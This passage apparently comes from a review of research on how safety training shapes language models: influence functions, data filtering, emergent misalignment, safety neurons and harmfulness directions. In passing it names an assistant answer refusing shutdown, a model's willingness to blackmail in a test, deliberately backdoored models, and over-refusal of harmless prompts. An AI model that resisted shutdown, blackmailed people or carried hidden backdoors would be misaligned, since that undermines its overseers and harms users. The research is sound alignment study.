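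Low overlap can also mislead, because related directions can have a cosine close to zero. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared the gradients of training examples with the direction that would return an aligned model to its pretrained state. Over all the weights, the cosine was about 0.006 even where the two were significantly related. Two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions typically have a much smaller cosine, about 0.00003. In one matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, restricting the comparison to the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119, while its correlation with the outcome of interest stayed about the same. Because the size of an overlap depends heavily on how many dimensions it covers, it means little without a baseline from the same model, with the same number of directions and similar amounts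 of training.

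## The case for tracing the change to training examples

Researchers use gradient conflict and parameter overlap to try to locate a change in the weights, but the results depend heavily on which weights or directions they compare. Some think it is more useful to ask which training examples produced a behaviour. Training examples, unlike weights, are readable, and developers can delete or rewrite the ones that cause trouble. In principle, researchers can also easily check an answer by changing the examples and retraining the model. Influence functions help them choose which examples to test.

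### Computing influence in a large model

To compute influence, one first needs a number that represents the behaviour. The gradient of that number is the query gradient. For a single answer, the number can be the answer's log-probability, but a broad behaviour shows up in many different answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data. They asked a misaligned model 44 questions, sampled ten answers to each and had a second model score every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). They then added up the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, weighting each by how far the answer's score s was from the average s̄ for that question:

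q = Σ (s − s̄) ∇log p(answer | question)

If a question had only two answers, with scores of 1 and 9, their weights would be −4 and +4. Anything the two gradients had in common, such as writing in English or giving advice, would cancel out. What remains is the direction that makes the aligned answer more likely and the misaligned one less likely. (Some researchers compute influence on interpretable features inside the model instead of on its answers.)

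The influence of a training example with gradient g is −qᵀH⁻¹g, where q is the query gradient and H is the Hessian of the training loss. Here a negative value means that giving the example more weight would make the model less aligned. Multiplying H⁻¹ by every training gradient would be very slow, so researchers multiply it by q once and take the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

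The curvature matrix is too large for even one exact multiplication. A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million entries, so its curvature matrix has about 280 trillion. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds on a simpler one called K-FAC. For a single token (a word or word fragment), the gradient for a weight matrix is δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. K-FAC assumes that a and δ vary independently. The layer's curvature can then be described by two much smaller matrices, the averages of aaᵀ and δδᵀ, which have 34 million entries in total. K-FAC also leaves out interactions between layers.

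EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one separately. For example, if a layer has one input and one output, and a and δ are both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the rest, then a² and δ² each average 2. K-FAC multiplies these averages and estimates the curvature as 4, while EK-FAC gives the correct value, the average of (aδ)², which is 8. If a were instead 2 on one half of the tokens and δ were 2 on the other half, with each 0 elsewhere, K-FAC would still give 4, but EK-FAC would give the correct value of 0.

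An older method, LiSSA, often needs thousands of steps for each query. EK-FAC was about as accurate and far faster, which let Grosse and colleagues study models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with the previous limit of 300 million. One of their queries was an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential training text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer talks with the crew who are about to leave it. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were unrelated to its meaning.

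They also found that influence was spread over many texts. If the same is true of safety training, deleting a few examples will rarely change much. But they studied only pretraining, included only the MLP layers and searched only part of the training data, so their results provide little direct evidence about safety training.

Another method takes less computation because it leaves out the Hessian and ranks examples by the cosine between their gradients and the query gradient. Paulo and colleagues tried both this method and EK-FAC. They compressed each module's gradients with a 256-dimensional random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between them. The projection typically changes the cosine between two unrelated gradients by about 1/√256, or 0.06, and combining many modules partly cancels these errors.

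### Which bad advice causes misalignment

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Before this training, more than 95% of its answers to the 44 questions were aligned. Afterwards, about 45% were misaligned (scored below 3). To test the influence scores, they removed a fifth of the examples and trained again from the same starting model, repeating this twelve times for each condition with four random initialisations and three orderings of the data.

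For comparison, the researchers ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier that rates prompts and answers for harmfulness. It labelled all the bad advice unsafe, but they could still use its probabilities to sort the examples from most to least harmful. The misalignment rates below are approximate.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
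| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | 47% |

The twelve retrainings matter because these differences are small. Each run produces 440 answers, so at a rate of 45%, answer sampling alone gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. A gap of 5 points between two single runs could easily be chance. With twelve runs in each group, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1 point, or somewhat more if training runs vary a lot. The effect is probably real, but a developer who removed a fifth of this dataset would still have a badly misaligned model.

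The rise after removing the least influential examples suggests that they had been diluting the effect of the others. But they were still harmful. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only 5% of the data, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% they chose, and even 20% is far above the original model's rate.

These tests used the extremes of the ranking, so a few unusual examples at each end could have produced the same results, even with no real differences in between. To check this, Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group separately. The least influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 points lower than a random tenth of the data did, and the most influential group gave a rate about 20 points higher. The rate rose from group to group, with a few exceptions, so the scores are informative across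 the whole dataset.

Some of this difference may come from how well each group of examples taught the narrow task. A model trained on the full dataset gave bad career advice about 95% of the time, but one trained on the least influential fifth did so just under 80% of the time. Examples that teach the model less about giving bad advice will also change its behaviour elsewhere less.

WildGuard did much better when Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. Given one example of each kind, it ranked the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time, while EK-FAC ranked the bad one as more influential 91.7% of the time. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, because the bad examples EK-FAC removed, though fewer, had a larger effect.

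EK-FAC ranked examples only slightly better than the plain cosine did, and both were far better than ranking examples by their length or by the model's loss on them. The small gap is encouraging for work on gradient conflict, which, like the plain cosine, leaves out curvature, but the comparison covers only one kind of fine-tuning.

### What makes an example influential

Influence scores rank training examples but don't show why one ranks above another. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing account of what makes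 an example influential.

The published examples give some idea of how the most and least influential training examples differ. In one of the most influential, the assistant tells someone returning to work after a three-year break to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the least influential, it tells a business analyst to read about negotiation and practise sales pitches with friends, which is thin advice but not obviously bad. Neither would cause serious harm, which may be why a harmfulness classifier distinguishes them poorly. But ten examples from each end of the ranking are too few to establish a pattern.

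The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten Qwen and Llama models, all of which became misaligned. On the car advice, the rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for two training runs of the same model. On the career and education advice, some pairs of models had a negative correlation. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores was generally less effective than using OLMo's own, though most models' scores still helped. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families.

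An example's influence depends partly on the model that learns from it. A developer who wanted to remove harmful training data once and train many models on the result could not rely on influence scores from only one of them.

### Harmless-looking data and rewritten answers

Tracing influence should be most useful when the responsible examples look harmless, because a filter for harmful content would miss them. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched ordinary instruction data for examples that weaken a model's safety. They found that harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples weakened it much more than random examples did.

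The ranking depended on the query, however. With a query based only on harmful examples, the lowest-ranked data also did considerable damage, although it should have been the safest. The ranking made sense only after the query was changed. Two gradients can be similar for reasons unrelated to safety, and a poorly chosen query does not distinguish this similarity from the safety-related kind.

The bad-advice experiments removed examples from a narrow dataset. Safety data is usually a small part of a large, varied mixture, and removing examples from such mixtures has worked less well. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked 64,000 examples from a general instruction dataset by their influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They selected 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking.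 They then retrained the model after deleting these examples, after doubling their weight, and after rewriting their answers while keeping the questions.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights and different numbers of examples did not produce a consistent relationship between the weight and the result. Influence functions predict the effect of changing an example's weight, so these results are direct evidence against them.

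Rewriting the answers as abstentions had a much larger effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to help rewritten | Examples predicted to hurt rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
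| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models wrongly abstained more often, but their overall accuracy stayed close to the original, so they had not simply started refusing everything. Most of the improvement was on questions with no known answer and questions based on a false premise, the two kinds that the query covered.

This success shows that the scores were good at finding examples where a new answer would have a large effect. It does not confirm what the influence function predicted about the original examples, because rewriting an example changes its gradient. Many of the selected examples, from both ends of the ranking, involved unanswerable questions. On OLMo2-1B, ranking by the size of the influence and ignoring its sign worked about as well as the full score, which suggests that the scores mainly identified relevant examples. Luo and colleagues also tried alternatives that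 included gradient dot products and cosines, and most did little better than random selection. Curvature therefore seems to have mattered more here than in the bad-advice experiments.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's safety score, as a percentage, on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Without any changes to the data, the score was 79.2.

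| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to help refusal | Predicted to hurt refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite answers as refusals | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Rewrite answers as compliance | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| Double their weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Delete them | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |

Ranking examples by influence clearly helped in choosing where to add refusals. For compliant answers, it made almost no difference on this test, since rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage as rewriting the best-ranked ones. It did matter on HarmBench, where the score fell from 84.1 to 41.6 with the best-ranked examples and to 63.1 with random ones. Deleting random examples lowered both scores by about three points. Differences of that size are probably noise, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of deletion.

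As refusals became stronger, the score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, fell from 51.6 to 25.2. Luo and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusal, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the score also fell to 25.2 when they rewrote the same examples to show compliance.

They also checked whether rewriting answers harmed general ability, but only for abstention on OLMo2-1B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.7% to 36.2% when they rewrote influential examples as abstentions, and to 35.5% when they rewrote random ones. Rewriting the examples that most influenced abstention therefore did no more harm to mathematics than rewriting random ones. Finding the examples whose rewriting would most harm mathematics would require using mathematics as the query.

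### The dispute over whether influence functions work

Doubts about influence functions in neural networks began with much smaller models. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained small networks to classify iris flowers, a task so simple that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They then removed training examples one at a time, continued training and compared the real changes in loss with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.51 without it.

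The estimates also became worse as Basu and colleagues made the networks deeper or wider. Increasing the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. They attribute this partly to higher curvature, which makes a first-order approximation less accurate. The quality of the estimates varied with the test example too. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even the results of actual retraining were too noisy to judge the estimates against.

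Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, replied that the validation might be at fault. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times with different random initialisations and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They also criticised rank correlation as a measure, giving two cases that both scored about 0.85 although the predictions matched the real changes well in only one.

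They also criticize the retraining method. To save time, Basu and colleagues continued training from the existing weights after removing an example, instead of starting over. Epifano and colleagues found that this went smoothly for the iris network, but that the test loss jumped sharply for a network trained on handwritten digits. The jump suggests that this network had left its original minimum, in which case the change in loss reflects the move to a different minimum as well as the missing example.

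This reply weakens the evidence against influence functions but offers little evidence for them. In Epifano and colleagues' own tests, the correlation fell sharply for larger image networks. If the validation procedure is unreliable, the early successes that relied on it are also in doubt. Epifano and colleagues concede that they could not determine exactly where the procedure fails.

They also point out that removing one example from a large dataset should have almost no effect. Each example makes up about 0.7% of the iris data but less than 0.002% of the digit data, where random variation between training runs can easily hide the effect of removing it. Removing a large group of examples at once avoids this problem.

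Tests on language models raised new doubts about influence functions. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of harmless ones. They then checked whether the training example ranked as most influential on a harmful answer was harmful. On Llama-2, it was at least 92% of the time when half of the training data was harmful. When 8% of the data was harmful, the success rate was at most 7.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Simply comparing the model's internal activity on the training example and the answer succeeded 98% of the time.

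A result below chance suggests a systematic error rather than a lack of information. In the example Li and colleagues give, two of the methods traced an answer about insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. A few harmless examples with very large gradients may have dominated the dot products, and using cosines would remove the effect of gradient size. Li and colleagues also did not test EK-FAC, and they assumed that harmful examples must be the most influential, which He and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt. However, in a separate test that did involve retraining, data selected by internal activity gave better models on two of three tasks.

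They propose three reasons for the failures. The first is that when the Hessian has low rank, damping makes its inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the curvature has no effect. That is true for most directions, but not for those with high curvature. A direction with nine times as much curvature as damping gets a tenth of the weight of a direction with no curvature, and training gradients tend to lie in high-curvature directions.

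Another proposed reason why influence functions fail on language models is that the model may not have converged, which is a problem because their derivation assumes convergence. The last proposed reason is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights of Llama-2 by the same distance, 0.13, but harmful requests succeeded about 91% of the time after the harmful fine-tuning and less than 1% of the time after the harmless fine-tuning. However, influence depends on the direction of a change as well as its size, so this comparison does not show that influence functions measure the wrong thing.

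A more recent test did include EK-FAC. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and used various methods to choose which half of the mixture to remove. The misalignment rate was 18.7% with the full mixture and 13.9% after random removal. EK-FAC did only slightly better than random removal, at 12.2%. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity lowered the rate to 2.7%, and a language model that read each example lowered it to zero.

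EK-FAC left 1,751 of the bad examples in the data. Another method based on internal activity left more, 1,942, but led to only half as much misalignment (6.1%). EK-FAC seems to have missed the examples that mattered most, the opposite of what Paulo and colleagues found in their mixture. The reason is unclear, because the studies removed different shares of the data and may have built their queries differently, and Rosser and Lee give no error bars. If bad examples are easy to recognise, reading them evidently works better. Influence is more useful when all the candidates look alike, as they did in the dataset of only bad advice.

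Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven behaviours that a model showed after training on 25,000 general instruction examples. One was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording of this kind, but removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by any of the methods did not make the model say it less often. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the seven behaviours. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned them in earlier training, and that almost any training as an assistant would bring them out.

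Refusal was the exception. Training on code did not increase it, removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding such examples to the coding data restored it. This supports tracing safety training to examples, although a language model and the classifier on internal activity found the relevant examples better than EK-FAC did. It also suggests why Luo and colleagues saw so little effect from deletion. Rosser and Lee removed 10% or 25% of the data, while Luo and colleagues removed 2.5%, which may have left the model many other refusals to learn from.

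### What retraining can settle

A retraining test avoids much of this dispute because it is valid whether or not the model had converged or the Hessian was accurate. If removing the top-ranked examples reduces a behaviour more than removing random ones, the ranking contains information about what causes the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues also avoided the main faults that Epifano and colleagues identified by starting every run from the model as it was before it was trained on the bad advice, removing over a thousand examples at a time, and comparing the resulting behaviour directly instead of relying on a correlation.

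The individual influence scores may still be inaccurate. The estimated influence of a group is the sum of its members' scores, which assumes that examples do not interact. Suppose either of two near-identical examples is enough to teach a behaviour. Removing only one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the behaviour, so no pair of individual scores can predict all the results.

The bad-advice data seems to contain a lot of this redundancy. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only the most influential 1% of examples, repeated to keep the number of updates the same, they got most of the misalignment back. But removing the top 20%, including that 1%, lowered the misalignment rate by only 5 points. The top examples are therefore nearly sufficient to cause misalignment but far from necessary. There may be no single set of examples that can be named as the cause, and a developer could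 delete a set that is enough to produce the behaviour without making the model much safer. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal interactions between examples.

An example's effect also depends on the random seed. Averaging over twelve runs shows what an example does in a typical run, but someone investigating a deployed model wants to know what it did in the run that produced that model. Two runs of the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so some of the top examples for one run would not be top examples for another. Retraining cannot recover what happened in the original run, because each new run goes differently.

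The result also depends on the query. Paulo and colleagues built theirs from the questions they later used to measure misalignment, which could have made the scores look better than they were. But when they built the query from only half of the questions, the scores worked about as well on the full set. Queries built from one type of question, such as those about safety, also predicted misalignment on the other types. The exact choice of questions therefore seems to matter little for emergent misalignment, but in the safety erosion that He and colleagues studied, changing the query changed which examples looked dangerous.

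None of these experiments used influence to trace a loss of general ability to particular safety examples. Doing so would require a query for each ability at risk, so someone would have to know which abilities to check. Cai and colleagues' conflict map has the same weakness, because it depends on the subjects in its calibration set. For mathematics, a developer could score every safety example by its influence on GSM8K answers, remove the most damaging fifth and retrain several times. If this preserved more mathematical ability than removing a random fifth, for the same level of safety, it would be good evidence that particular examples cause part of the alignment tax.

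## The case for intervening on internal activity

Even a correct list of the responsible training examples would not show what a model learned from them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini picked up from supervised fine-tuning, such as a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test scenario. Replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with another model's answers removed this trait, but deleting the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which characteristics of the data produce such traits.

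Mechanistic interpretability researchers think the way to find out what safety training changed is to look inside the model. They compare its internal activity before and after training to find the parts that differ, then alter the activity of those parts and see whether the behaviour changes. This measures the effect of a change directly, whereas gradients and influence scores estimate it.

### Finding the neurons that safety training changed

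Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (later retitled *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*). They first fine-tuned each pretrained model on ordinary conversations, then used DPO on about 42,500 pairs of answers to teach it to prefer the less harmful answer in each pair. This gave them a base, a fine-tuned and a safety-trained version of each model.

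A *neuron* here is one entry in the middle of an MLP block. For each token it has an activation, a number that is multiplied by a fixed vector and added to the model's shared stream of activity. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 of these neurons. Comparing a neuron across two models makes sense only if it has the same function in both, so Chen and colleagues used a training method called (IA)³, which learns one multiplier for each neuron's activation and leaves the original weights unchanged.

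To find the neurons that safety training had changed, they had the fine-tuned model answer 200 prompts. They then ran both the fine-tuned and the safety-trained model on those prompts and answers, and recorded every neuron's activation at each token of the answers. A neuron's change score is the root mean square difference between its activations in the two models:

S = √(average of (a₁ − a₂)²)

Both models have to be given the same text, because otherwise much of the difference would come from the different words they had generated. The score S detects changes that an average would hide. If a neuron's activations on two tokens are 1 and 3 before training and 2 and 2 afterwards, the average stays at 2, but S is 1. Like the overlap measures in earlier sections, S has no sign, so it doesn't show whether training raised or lowered a neuron's activations.

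### Copying activity from one model to another

A high change score shows only that a neuron behaves differently after training. To test whether the difference affects the model's responses, Chen and colleagues used activation patching. Patching experiments usually look at a single predicted token, but a response can start harmlessly and turn harmful later, so they patched the model at every token. They ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and stored the activations of the chosen neurons. Then they ran the less safe model on the same text with those activations in place of its own, added the predicted token to the text, and repeated both runs for the next token.

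A separate model gave each response a cost score, where lower is safer. For scale, a list of pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4, and a refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. The table shows the effect of patching the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores into the fine-tuned models. The last column gives the share of the gap between the fine-tuned and safety-trained models that patching closed.

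| Model and test set | Fine-tuned | Patched | Safety-trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama-2, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Mistral, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

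These neurons make up 5.7% of the total in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Chen and colleagues report that patching them recovers over 90% of the safety-trained models' performance. They seem to have calculated this as a ratio of BeaverTails scores, which overstates the effect of patching, because Gemma already had 60% of the safety-trained score before any patching. The share of the gap that patching closes is a fairer measure, and it is still large.

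Chen and colleagues ran good controls. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect, and the effect of patching fell quickly for neurons further down the ranking. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. The patched models also predicted ordinary text about as well as they did before patching.

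Patching even worked on the base models, which had never learned to follow instructions. On BeaverTails, it closed 67% of the gap between the Llama-2 base model and the safety-trained one, and 90% when Chen and colleagues chose the neurons by comparing those two models. They conclude that safety neurons already exist in pretrained models and that safety training uses them.

This experiment shows that the activity of these neurons is enough to make a model much safer, but not that a safe model needs them. Neurons can be redundant, just as training examples can. If either of two neurons can trigger a refusal, patching in either one would produce refusals, so patching alone could make each look necessary. But switching off only one of them in a safe model would change nothing, so ablation alone could miss both.

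The choice of prompts and tokens also affects which neurons the method finds. Neurons found with harmful prompts had more effect on safety than those found with prompts about reasoning. When Chen and colleagues compared activations throughout the answer, the neurons they found closed 67% of the gap for the Llama-2 base model on HarmBench. When they compared activations only at the last token of the prompt, the neurons closed 18%. For the fine-tuned model, however, the two sets worked about equally well.

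### Shared neurons and the alignment tax

Chen and colleagues use "alignment tax" to mean the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. To explain it, they repeated their procedure with seven preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and the extraction of information from text. The neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly, and both correlated much less with the rankings for reasoning and information extraction. Those two abilities are a more useful baseline than chance, but dataset size may account for some of the difference in correlation, since one of the reasoning sets had only 984 examples.

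About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety list and the helpfulness list. If each list had 20,000 neurons, they shared three-quarters of their neurons. In Llama-2, two lists of that size would share only about 1,100 neurons by chance.

They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from a model trained for safety into one trained for helpfulness, and vice versa. An increase in cost means the model became less safe.

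| Model | Activity copied | Change in cost | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Helpful model into safe model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama-2 | Safe model into helpful model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral | Helpful model into safe model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral | Safe model into helpful model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | Helpful model into safe model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma | Safe model into helpful model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

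In all six cases, the patched model became more like the model that supplied the activity. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activation patterns from the same neurons.

The results support a weaker version of this claim. If the shared neurons accounted for the whole difference between the two models, the two swaps would have equal and opposite effects. But on Llama-2, swapping in the helpful model's activity raised helpfulness by 9.3 points, while swapping in the safe model's activity lowered it by only 3.5. On Mistral, the swap made the helpful model much safer with almost no loss of helpfulness. So other parts of the network also matter, and a compromise better than either model may exist. The experiment shows that two separately trained models use these neurons differently, but it doesn't show that no single pattern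 of activity could serve both aims.

Chen and colleagues also measured helpfulness on BeaverTails, whose prompts they use to provoke harmful answers. Refusing such a prompt is usually safe but unhelpful, so some trade-off between safety and helpfulness is almost built into the test. Cai and colleagues measured a different loss, in mathematical ability. The shared-neuron account gives little reason to expect that loss, because the neurons for reasoning overlapped much less with those for safety.

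The training method may also exaggerate the conflict. (IA)³ gives each neuron one multiplier for all prompts, so training can turn a neuron down for harmful requests and up for harmless ones only indirectly, through changes in earlier layers. Ordinary fine-tuning is far less constrained, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how it would affect safety neurons.

### What an overlap count misses

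Despite these limits, the experiment shows two objectives that share components but use them differently. An overlap count cannot detect this difference, and a gradient comparison can miss it.

Take a single neuron with multiplier m. Let the safety loss be (m − 0.5)² and the helpfulness loss (m − 1.5)², so that safety is best served by m = 0.5 and helpfulness by m = 1.5. Both losses depend on m, and any overlap count would include it. The gradients are 2(m − 0.5) for safety and 2(m − 1.5) for helpfulness:

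| m | Safety gradient | Helpfulness gradient | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | Agree: both raise m |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Conflict |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Agree: both lower m |

The gradients conflict only when m is between 0.5 and 1.5. If safety training starts at m = 2, it helps both objectives until m reaches 1.5, then begins to reduce helpfulness. A gradient diagnostic at the starting point would show perfect agreement. Training one model for each objective and comparing the neuron's activity in the two models would show straight away that the targets differ.

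In a real model, a neuron's best activation also depends on the prompt. Safety might require low activation on a request for malware but allow any activation on a request for a recipe, where helpfulness requires high activation. The two objectives are then compatible, even though they require different activations, as long as the network can distinguish the prompts. To tell this case from a true conflict, researchers would need to patch the neurons separately on harmful and harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues report the two-way patching only for BeaverTails.

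The drawback for a developer is that this kind of comparison needs finished models. Chen and colleagues had to train the safe model before they could find its safety neurons, so the comparison can explain an alignment tax only after training has produced it.

### Suppressed toxicity and reused neurons

Earlier work on preference training gives another example of a change that weights alone would not reveal. In 2024, Lee and colleagues studied how DPO makes GPT-2, a small and by then old model, less toxic. According to Chen and colleagues, the training left many of the toxicity-related neurons' weights largely unchanged and mainly suppressed the neurons' activations. Ranking neurons by how much their own weights changed would therefore have missed many of the relevant ones.

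Lee and colleagues attributed the reduction in toxicity to the model avoiding vectors that promote toxic words. Chen and colleagues looked for a similar explanation of their safety neurons but did not find one. The words that the top neurons promote include types of food, conjunctions and closing brackets, none of which has an obvious connection with safety. Chen and colleagues accept that patching identified which neurons affect safety but not how they affect it.

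Researchers also disagree about where the safety neurons are. Zhao and colleagues found them mostly in the attention layers and found them to be specific to each language. Chen and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, so they could not have found any in the attention layers. Their safety neurons were mostly in the deep layers in Llama-2 and Mistral, but mostly in the first and last layers in Gemma. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) partly reconciles the findings on language by reporting a separate set of safety neurons for each language and a very small subset that the languages share. The researchers tested how safety neurons affect refusals by both activating and suppressing them, which is a better check than patching in one direction.

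More recent work supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reached this conclusion by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. The fine-tuned models were ones that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor or emergent misalignment. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, much as the biography model of Zheng and colleagues kept its facts after it stopped using them.

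Shone and Dunlap's approach needs no additional training or labelled data. The neurons they selected steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Features can also reveal reuse that is hard to see in individual neurons. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activity before and after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples. They found several features that correspond to misaligned personas, and one, for a toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. This would explain why training on bad advice about one subject affects behaviour on others, because the training makes a general persona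 more active and that persona influences answers on every subject.

Paulo and colleagues used influence scores to identify which pieces of bad advice contributed most to emergent misalignment, but the scores don't show why. An answer might be influential because it strongly suggests a certain kind of character, which a persona feature could represent, but nobody has shown this for their examples. Comparing features before and after training can also mislead, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept. A feature that seems to have disappeared may only have moved away from the direction the autoencoder learned.

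### Harmfulness directions in Olmo 3

Comparing two finished models shows the total change but not when it happened. Maruyama and Pace followed Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions, through 39 checkpoints from the start of pretraining to the final Instruct model. At each one, they computed the average activity in layer 15 on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, and took the difference as the harmfulness direction:

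v = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They did this for harm in general and for seven kinds of harm, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations, with 1,000 prompts of each kind. They describe the work as exploratory.

The directions were similar within each of three stages (early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training) but less similar between stages. One of the clearest shifts came between the base model and the first version with supervised fine-tuning. The directions after fine-tuning, after DPO and in the final model were all similar. This is consistent with Engels and Nanda's view that supervised fine-tuning is responsible for many safety-relevant properties, although they studied behaviour in a different model.

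However, the shift was almost identical for all seven kinds of harm. The average activity on harmless prompts also moved in step with the average on harmful ones throughout training. Maruyama and Pace therefore attribute most of the movement to a general reorganisation of the model. Someone who compared only harmful prompts could easily have mistaken this movement for an effect of safety training. But the directions for privacy violations and hate speech, which had been furthest from general harm, moved closer to it during supervised fine-tuning, although the seven directions never merged into one.

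Maruyama and Pace's attempt to check the directions is a useful warning about reading meaning into internal activity. They measured how well each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, using the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). This probability was above 0.9 even near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing, because the harmful prompts contained different words from the harmless ones. When they had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early values fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

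A meaningless direction could also score very well by luck in late checkpoints. Over 20 runs with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" shuffled, the average score was 0.51, as expected, but scores from individual runs varied widely in those checkpoints.

Steering is a stricter test, because a direction that only tracks vocabulary should not control behaviour. Maruyama and Pace added multiples of each direction to the final model's activity and measured how often it refused a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Directions from very early checkpoints either broke the model or had no reliable effect. Those from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards changed refusals in the expected way, but only modestly, and those from post-training worked much better. So a usable harmfulness direction seems to exist well before safety training, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that safety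 neurons already exist in base models.

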